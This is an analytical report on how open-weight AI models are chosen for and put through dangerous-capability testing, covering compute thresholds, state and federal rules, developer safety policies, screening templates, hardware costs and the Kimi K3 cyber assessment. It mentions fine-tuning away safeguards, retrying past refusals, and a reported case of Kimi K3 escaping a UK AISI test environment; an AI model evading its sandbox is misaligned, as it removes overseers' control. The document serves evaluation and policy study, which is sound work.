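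Still, compute has a practical advantage over a capability score, because the developer can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tries to bring out the model's abilities. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, someone would have to test models to find out which ones it covered. Evaluators face the same circular problem when they pick likely leaders. The AI Act partly addresses the weaknesses of compute by letting the Commission designate models individually and directing it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes that necessary.

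### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

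SB 53 doesn't prescribe a particular test or score, so a company could set a weak threshold and still comply. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed after the governor signed it brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Illinois legislators considered regulating frontier developers in SB 315.

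California's law has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a foreign company that only publishes weights could in principle be liable. Alibaba and Xiaomi would easily meet the revenue threshold. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is harder to reach. V4 Pro is estimated to have used less than a tenth of that amount, and even Llama 3.1 used less than half. If a Chinese developer did cross the threshold, California would still have to establish jurisdiction over it and then collect any penalty. A company with no American office, customers or assets would have little to lose by ignoring the state.

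### The White House testing framework

The federal government tests models before release only if developers agree to it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for cybersecurity testing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials are to use classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

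The framework left out open-weight models at first. Officials previewed it to companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, citing sources, that it applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework didn't clearly define either condition. The government would have 30 days to review a covered model before release.

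The framework therefore excluded Chinese open-weight models as well, as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported. That made little difference, because Chinese developers had no obvious reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exclusion mattered more for American companies that publish weights, since they might have taken part.

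Officials soon appeared to reconsider. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The White House finalized the framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't confirm whether officials made the change.

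CAISI can test open-weight models whether or not the framework includes them. Including them would mainly help by moving the test earlier, when the developer could still decide to keep the weights private.

A second voluntary arrangement, the White House accord of 29 September, has six signatories, none of them Chinese. At least four, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish some open-weight models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks among the commitments, along with outside evaluations. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

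### Developers' own safety policies

Many large developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will run tests. The policies reverse the AI Act's order, because the company first tests its most advanced models and the results then determine which safeguards it must add.

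Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. This condition is much harder for an open-weight model to meet, which is why OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned versions had reached High, OpenAI would have had trouble justifying the release under its policy.

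Policies also differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold stays the same as other AI models improve. Under Meta's policy, the question is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, Meta can argue that its own does not uniquely enable an attack. This approach covers only marginal risk, the risk each release adds, so it misses the danger that builds up over a series of releases.

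OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing models, despite the fixed baseline in its policy. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the company released the model after concluding, without external oversight, that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

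METR's list includes several companies that publish open weights, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A company can have a policy without publishing the results. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of its latest open-weight models against its own framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one.

Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company was on the list in December 2025. Yet Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both promised to publish such policies when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, with no further capability testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that releases open-weight models, did publish a risk framework in July 2025, written with the consultancy Concordia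 AI, as well as test results for a range of models.

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which no law is known to have required. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights permanently.

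## What happens to open-weight models that miss the threshold

Most open-weight models fall below the legal thresholds and don't look strong enough for a government institute to pick them for testing. Some get no dangerous-capability test. Others get a test whose results stay mostly private, or one that outside researchers run after release.

### Missing and partial results

Evaluators seldom disclose which models they skipped, so it is hard to know how many go untested. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It used four criteria for whether tests account for the particular risks of publishing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Families that met none may still have had tests designed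 for closed models, so these results don't show how many models went untested.

A testing programme can also exclude all open-weight models, as the White House framework apparently did at first. MacCarthy (2026) objected in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this would exempt models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones.

Evaluators can also leave out models they have already tested when they change their tests. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-measured 14 of its 33 models, 11 of which counted as state of the art. METR preferred leading models, but it also left out some older ones because they were no longer publicly available and others because they would have needed major changes to the test software. The old results are still online, but nobody can compare the 19 omitted models with newer ones on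 the new tasks.

UK AISI's internal work in 2025 is the clearest case of a test with only a summary published. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the models it tested had trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, but it didn't name the models, say how many there were, or publish their scores. The range doesn't show whether most of the models were closer to 6 months behind or 10. A company that runs one of these models can't tell from the summary how good the model is at hacking. Outsiders also can't check UK AISI's claim that the gap has since narrowed, because the 2025 results are private.

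CAISI is more open about some weaker models, which it plots on its capability chart but excludes from the trend lines. This is a reasonable way to measure how fast the leading models improve, and readers interested in more typical models can still see the other results.

### Later tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test an open-weight model whether or not an institute has chosen it. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Both found that it performed about as well as leading American models on benchmarks for investigating attacks or discovering flaws. GLM-5.2 was an obvious candidate for testing, but the companies could have downloaded a much less prominent model just as easily.

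Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a better example of a model that the institutes seem to have passed over. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Moonshot released it in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, although it had state-of-the-art results in searching and browsing the web. Outside researchers later filled some of the gap with *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, so it has had more scrutiny than the table of published assessments shows.

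Its successor, Kimi K3, was assessed jointly by UK AISI and CAISI, but only for cyber risk. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covered other subjects, including misalignment, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The audit tested Moonshot's hosted version with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and the published weights on a third party's servers with reasoning off and no filter. It also ran the same tests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison.

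Testing the weights without the company's filter is important because an attacker would use them that way. But Agarwal changed the filter, the host and the reasoning setting together, so a difference between the two versions could come from any of these changes. Agarwal also worked alone and self-published the audit. It appeared on 10 August 2026, about two weeks after the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. Results published after a release can still serve as a warning to users and hosting platforms, but they come too late to inform the decision to release.

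### METR's screening procedure for weaker models

A developer could instead give every model a cheap test and save the expensive ones for models that do well on it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for a company policy of this kind. METR wrote it for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, and left many of the numbers blank for them to fill in.

Under the template, a developer may treat a model as safe to release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it meets three conditions. The first is that the model falls below a general capability threshold, which means scoring below a chosen level on each of several ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single high score therefore triggers fuller testing. METR suggests setting the levels somewhat below the best results of early 2024. One of its reference points is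 GPT-4o's 85.7% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

The model must also be below the "pre-hazard" thresholds, which use easy-to-run tests of skills closer to the feared harms. For biology, METR suggests ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. METR also lists tests of finding software flaws, and tests of programming, where skill would be an early sign that a model could automate AI research. It recommends setting the pre-hazard thresholds well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. For example, a developer might choose 45% for ProtocolQA, and a model that scored 50% would go on to fuller tests even though it was far from expert level.

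The third condition is that the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences. A model trained on such data could be poor at mathematics and general knowledge and still be good at designing proteins, so the first two conditions might not catch it. METR doesn't offer a substitute test for these models, but notes that biological design tools may need evaluations beyond those in the template.

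If any of the three conditions fails, the developer has to run what METR calls the capability evaluation process. The developer looks for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, and checks whether the model still fails them after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort should match what a malicious actor with the full weights might try, including fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, giving it better tools and combining several copies. The developer can sometimes skip the tests if the model is generally no more capable than one that has already been through them. An outside organisation reviews the developer's report. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it must add safeguards or stop development and deployment.

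Any screening procedure has the weakness of relying on low scores as evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". METR partly addresses this by setting the thresholds low, so that a model can be more capable than its score indicates and still not be dangerous. It also concedes that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities.

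The reference scores are out of date. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models from late 2025 or early 2026 on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, so they would almost certainly exceed thresholds based on scores from early 2024, as would most of the models that evaluators now argue about. The screening procedure would still be useful for small models and small developers, but nearly every major release would go on to full testing.

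A developer could update the general threshold to match today's leading models, and METR allows such changes. This would reduce the number of full tests, but it would also exempt models that the developer would have considered worth investigating two years earlier. Those models would be just as dangerous as before, even though they were further behind the leaders. The pre-hazard thresholds are better in this respect because they are partly tied to human experts, whose abilities don't rise with each new model.

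### Whether open weights need a lower threshold

METR's template doesn't set separate thresholds for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that these models should have lower thresholds, and say that nobody had previously set out risk thresholds specific to them. Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI developed the framework jointly, and its recommendations are for developers in general.

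Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing the same danger threshold at a lower score than a closed model. They argue that a developer can assess a closed model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, because that is how people will use it. An open-weight model needs a worst-case assessment of what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by training them further.

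They give two reasons for the lower score. The developer no longer controls where people run the model or what they connect it to, and publishing the weights gives access to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and expertise as the developer. One skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to use. UK AISI found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo current methods for making models resist tampering.

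Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend an overall judgment that also considers society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from the harm. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year, depending on whether most companies have patched their software. This approach is sensible, but it gives a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants.

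The opposing argument is that a developer should judge its model by marginal risk, comparing it with what attackers can already get, and that a low score relative to existing models is a reason to test less. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison, which OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

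The other part of the reply is the burden of testing. Casper and colleagues point out that tests involving fine-tuning require especially large amounts of computing, and that thousands of models exist. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues for using the less burdensome of two tests when they are equally effective. That condition matters because a less burdensome test that misses dangerous models is not equally effective.

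Tse and colleagues accept much of the marginal-risk argument, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They recommend the most intensive tests for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those level with it, and "simplified evaluation" for those well below it. Z.ai benefits from simplified evaluation if its models trail the American leaders, but the framework doesn't define "well below" in months or points. A model can also be well below the closed frontier and still cross the lower danger threshold, in which case a dangerous model would seem to get a lighter test.

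Özcan and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the developer, proposing tiers of release in which a developer earns greater openness by demonstrating safety in context. A developer that had done no tests could not then use its low ranking to justify publishing the weights.

### An example with numbers

Suppose evaluators score a cyber test out of 100, and a model becomes useful to criminals of modest skill at around 60 points if no safeguards stop them. A developer wants to publish Model X, which scores 47 as released and 62 after malicious fine-tuning. An older open-weight model, Y, reaches 57 after the same fine-tuning. The leading closed model scores 85, but its developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempted attacks. The table shows what happens if 1,000 criminals each try one attack.

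| Model | Score | Attempts that safeguards stop | Success rate of the rest | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, fine-tuned | 57 | 0 | 2% | 20 |
| X, fine-tuned | 62 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Closed leader | 85 | 950 | 40% | 20 |

If the developer applies the threshold of 60 to the model as released, X passes because it scores 13 points below the threshold. If the developer instead follows Tse and colleagues and lowers the threshold to 45, to allow for a 15-point gain from fine-tuning, X crosses it. This is the right result, because publishing X would lead to 80 more successful attacks than Y already makes possible.

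Comparing scores can understate X's marginal risk, because points don't measure harm. X is only five points better than Y, but those points matter a great deal if they carry it past the level at which attacks start to work. The closed leader scores 85, 23 points more than X, but it is of limited use to criminals who can't get past its safeguards.

The marginal-risk argument is much stronger if Y scores 63 after fine-tuning. Criminals could then already do nearly everything with Y that they could do with X. If Y is equally cheap and easy to run, holding back X would prevent few attacks and deprive legitimate users of a model. The argument therefore depends on there being an existing open-weight model that exceeds the same danger level when tested with its safeguards removed. Zhang warns that evaluators often struggle to agree on the baseline for such comparisons.

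Even a good baseline can mislead if it changes with every release. For example, five open-weight models might score 50, 53, 56, 59 and 62 after fine-tuning. Each developer could truthfully say that its model is only three points better than the last, but together the five releases would take criminals from well below the danger level to above it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's biology threshold, would also prevent this.

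The lower threshold also catches models that stay well below the danger level, because fine-tuning doesn't add 15 points to every model. Model Z might score 47 as released, the same as X, but only 50 after fine-tuning because its developer filtered the training data. Both models cross the lower threshold, and the only way to tell them apart is to fine-tune them both. Crossing it is therefore a good reason to run a fuller test, but weak grounds on its own for blocking a release.

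This also limits the cost. Suppose a short test costs $1,000 per model and a full test with fine-tuning costs $50,000. Screening 30 models costs $30,000. If three of them score above 60, the total with full tests is $180,000. If ten score above 45, it is $530,000. Giving all 30 the full test would cost $1.5 million. The lower threshold catches X, which the higher one misses, but it costs an extra $350,000, which would be a lot for a non-profit group but not for a large developer.

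### Why rank is a poor guide to harm

The example assumes that a model can become useful to attackers while it is still far behind the leader, and recent cyber tests suggest that this is realistic. UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The two institutes still judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access to the network.

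The security company XBOW found something similar in tests of many models between January and July 2026. Its choice of models made such a finding more likely, because the company concentrated on the strongest models in each price category instead of the strongest overall. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 among them, along with closed models such as Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1.

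In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said the main change is that cheaper models are "crossing a certain threshold" at which they provide net value at a lower price, not that they are catching up with the leaders. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model would get lost in a long, complex task, so more time didn't help. He said users can now give a cheap model many more attempts, and it sometimes overtakes the leader.

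Simple arithmetic shows why the threshold matters so much. If a model has probability p of success in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A small rise in a model's success rate from zero to 3% can matter more to an attacker than the remaining difference between 3% and 60%, because a cheap model can be run many times. UK AISI estimates that one full run on its network simulation costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose that on some simpler target Opus succeeds 60% of the time and V4 Pro only 3%. For the same $85, V4 Pro would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97⁷¹, or about 88%. But if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step, even a thousand attempts would fail.

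This calculation makes the cheap model look somewhat better than it is. Failed attempts are rarely independent, and in a real network they may set off alarms, which UK AISI's simulations don't penalise. XBOW's evidence is also limited because the company sells security testing, most of the models it highlights are closed, and Ziegler's view that cheap models already make sense for attackers is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement of actual crime. Still, the evidence is strong enough that an evaluator shouldn't assume a low-ranked model is harmless. It would be better to test whether the model can complete a particular attack at a price that criminals would pay.

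### When to test an old model again

A model that was below the danger threshold at release may later cross it. The published weights don't change, but people write better scaffolds, connect the model to new tools and fine-tune it for particular tasks. GLM-5.3 showed how much a base model can improve through further training in about two months.

Changing only the test software can affect the results. When METR moved to a new system, it ran several models on the same tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, at a 50% chance of success, was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. These differences were within METR's wide error margins, so some may be noise, but METR found that two models did significantly better with the old software. Scaffolds built by determined attackers could make a bigger difference.

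eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks in Graphistry's test, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own scaffold, and treats this as a sign that tools change the outcome. They may well do so, but the two results also come from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Measuring what better tools add to GLM-5.2 would require running it with and without them.

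Under METR's template, a developer repeats the full evaluation when a new model uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated, and at least every six months regardless of compute, to allow for improvements made after the initial training. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. Their rule would have applied to GLM-5.3. However, the developer has to know about the change, and often won't know what strangers have done with its weights.

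Outside evaluators can't retest every old model and all its modified copies, so they have to prioritise. It makes more sense to retest a model that came within a few points of a danger level than one that fell far short, and a widely downloaded copy with its refusals removed, or one trained for hacking, than an obscure variant. If a new scaffold greatly improves one open-weight model, it makes sense to try it on others of similar ability. There is less reason to retest a model if a newer one is better, just as cheap and able to run on the same hardware, because an attacker would probably use the newer one. A small old model that runs on a laptop may still be worth retesting if its replacements need a data centre.

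Retesting also works only if the evaluator keeps the old tasks. When METR changed its tasks and software, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and random noise. An evaluator who retested an open-weight model only on new tasks might mistake a change of that size for a real gain or loss in ability.

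One advantage of open weights is that anyone who has kept a copy of the model can test it years later. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as happened with some of those METR could no longer measure. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous by then, Tse and colleagues say the response would have to come from the wider ecosystem, for example hosting platforms that restrict access to the model and its copies. Defenders can also find out which attacks the model has made easier and fix those weaknesses first.

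## How evaluators get access: downloaded weights, hosted services and hardware

Evaluators need enough hardware to run a downloaded model, and few own machines that can handle the largest open models, which now have more than a trillion parameters. An evaluator can rent machines and run the weights itself, pay to use the developer's service, or pay another company that hosts the same model. This choice determines which tests are possible and how far the scores can be trusted.

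| Route | Tests it allows | What can go wrong | Cost for a very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the downloaded weights | Any test, including fine-tuning and removing refusals | Wrong settings, or a compressed copy that performs worse | Rent for a dozen or more GPUs, plus engineers' time |
| The developer's service | Prompts and tool use, sometimes before the weights are public | Hidden filters, usage limits and unannounced changes; the developer can see the test tasks | A price per token |
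| Another company's servers | Prompts and tool use, often without the developer's filters | Altered settings or compression; the host can see the test tasks | A price per token |

### How CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the weights itself on rented cloud servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations on how much text the model could read and write, how randomly it chose its words, what standing instructions it received, how long it could reason, and whether its earlier reasoning stayed available in later steps.

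A mistake in any of these settings can make a model seem less capable than it is. If a model needs 60,000 tokens to work through a problem and the software stops it at 30,000, it scores zero because it never gives an answer. If the software discards the model's reasoning between steps, the model may retry a way into a network that it had already ruled out.

To rule out such mistakes, CAISI checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. This check takes little effort, and any evaluator could copy it. However, it only tests the model's answers to short questions. In a cyber test, the model has to issue dozens or hundreds of commands, and a fault in how the software passes them along could sharply lower the cyber score without affecting the GPQA-Diamond score.

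Reproducing a published score on a test where the model uses tools would be a better check, but the result is harder to interpret. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which CAISI thinks is likely due to differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budget. A mismatch on that test therefore wouldn't show that someone had set up the model wrongly.

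Evaluators who run the weights themselves also keep their test tasks private, so the developer can't train on them. One of CAISI's tests, PortBench, consists of private programming tasks that DeepSeek had no chance to see, because CAISI never sent them to DeepSeek's servers. CAISI is more cautious about the "semi-private" puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which some third parties may have seen.

Evaluators can't protect their tasks this way when they test closed models. Every PortBench task that CAISI gave to GPT-5.5 had to go through a service that OpenAI controls or licenses. A contract can forbid the company from keeping the tasks or training on them, but the evaluator has to trust the company to comply.

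UK AISI also avoided the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, though it doesn't say whether it ran the weights itself or used another host. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but UK AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. If a model kept refusing, an evaluator with the weights could fine-tune it to stop, which most hosted services don't allow.

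### The hardware bill for a trillion parameters

The main obstacle to running a very large model is memory. A computer has to hold all the parameters, even if the model uses only a few percent of them for each token. The minimum is

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 GPU holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 GPUs. Since these GPUs usually come in servers of eight, an evaluator would rent three servers, or 24 GPUs, and use the spare memory for the text the model is working on. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, this costs $72 an hour, or about $12,000 a week.

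A government institute can afford the $12,000 needed to run Kimi K3 for a week. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A week would cost it about 0.1% of its annual funding. For a graduate student or a small non-profit, $12,000 may be the whole project's budget, and part of the week would go on getting the software to work.

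Fine-tuning can cost far more. A common rule of thumb is that changing all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also has to store the planned adjustments. Kimi K3 would need about 320 H200s, which would cost about $160,000 a week at the same assumed price. Evaluators can avoid most of this cost by training a small set of added weights instead, although this may not bring out as much of the model's ability.

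Evaluators can also compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters and that Z.ai publishes them at one byte each, which would fit on one server of eight H200s. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter instead of the official eight, so it must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Testing such a copy would show what someone with modest hardware can do, but it could underestimate the full model because the copy may be noticeably worse at long tasks.

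Hosted services are much cheaper for short tests because many customers share the machines. UK AISI's ten attempts with V4 Pro would have cost $12 at advertised prices. At one byte per parameter, the model needs two servers with eight H200s each, which together would cost more than $1,100 a day in the example.

### What hosts can change without telling anyone

An evaluator who uses a hosted model sends it text and gets text back, but can't see how the host runs it. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* lists three levels of reasoning effort, and Z.ai tells anyone who wants to reproduce its scores to keep the highest. On one benchmark, Z.ai let the model write up to 163,840 tokens in a single answer. A hosting company that wanted to save money could choose a lower level of effort or a much shorter limit, and its customers might notice only that the model seemed a little worse than advertised.

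Customers of hosted services may not know which model they are using. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Someone who has downloaded the weights can check that the files match the published ones exactly, while a hosting company's customer has to trust the company to say which model it is running.

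CAISI's method of reproducing a published score also works on hosted models, and would catch the worst faults. It is less useful for detecting filters, because a filter that blocks requests about hacking would not affect a score on science questions. Evaluators can look for refusals in the transcripts, but a filter might instead send risky requests to a weaker model without telling the user, and the weaker model's failures would be hard to distinguish from those of the model being tested.

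A big advantage of the developer's service is that it may open before the weights are public. Other companies usually get the model only after the weights are released, and some then need the developer's permission to host it. To assess a model while the results could still affect the decision to release it, outsiders therefore need the developer's service or private access to the weights.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

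Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. If they started testing when the service opened, they had about five working days.

The institutes ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations", which they attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't explain what was specific about it. Moonshot may have been short of computing power, since Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launch. The institutes may also have been reluctant to send private tasks to a Chinese company's servers. However, they ran "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network described earlier, which UK AISI built and keeps private. If they used Moonshot's servers, the company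 could have seen ten attempts at the network, including one that succeeded.

The other main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage the model reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. The leading American models scored about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

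| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that reached the top level | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never reached the top level of ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. On the simulated network, it had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that the model did about half the work. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

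The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is especially uncertain. CAISI normally combines results from several benchmarks, but for Kimi K3 it had to rely on ExploitBench alone, so the overall estimate was based on 41 flaws in one piece of browser software. CAISI therefore gave it a wider margin of error.

UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 itself once the weights were released. Moonshot then published the weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Access to the weights removed the hosting problem. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it still relied on the selective set of tests, and neither institute appears to have published a fuller assessment by early December.

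Others tested Kimi K3 after its release, but their work does not replace the missing cyber tests. Agarwal's audit in August covered subjects other than hacking. Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that the security company Frontier Security saw the model get out of a UK AISI testing environment.

One possible explanation is that the American centre, CAISI, was publishing less. Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular models had stopped. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so this can't be the full explanation. It also still issues guidance. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI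 helps people. None of this explains why UK AISI has published no follow-up of its own. UK AISI may have run the tests and kept the results private, as it did with open-weight models in 2025.

### What 41 tasks and ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 reached the top level of ExploitBench on none of the 41 tasks, but this doesn't prove that it never could. Suppose that each task is an independent draw and that the model has the same probability p of success on every one. The chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

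p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%.

If the true success rate were above 7%, the test would produce zero successes less than one time in twenty. So the test rules out a rate as high as the leading American models' 20 in 41, but not a rate of 3% or 5%. As XBOW's results suggested, a success rate of a few percent can be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

The 7% figure assumes that results on the 41 flaws are independent. All of the flaws are in V8, so if Kimi K3 lacked one technique that every V8 attack needs, it would fail on all 41. Its success rate against other software could then be well above 7%. The tasks are also not a random sample of the flaws an attacker might find, because the benchmark's designers chose them.

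Kimi K3's one success in ten is even less precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45% by the usual exact method. The best closed models completed the network six and seven times out of ten. The interval for six out of ten is 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses what happened in the failed attempts, and the American models were far ahead by that measure.

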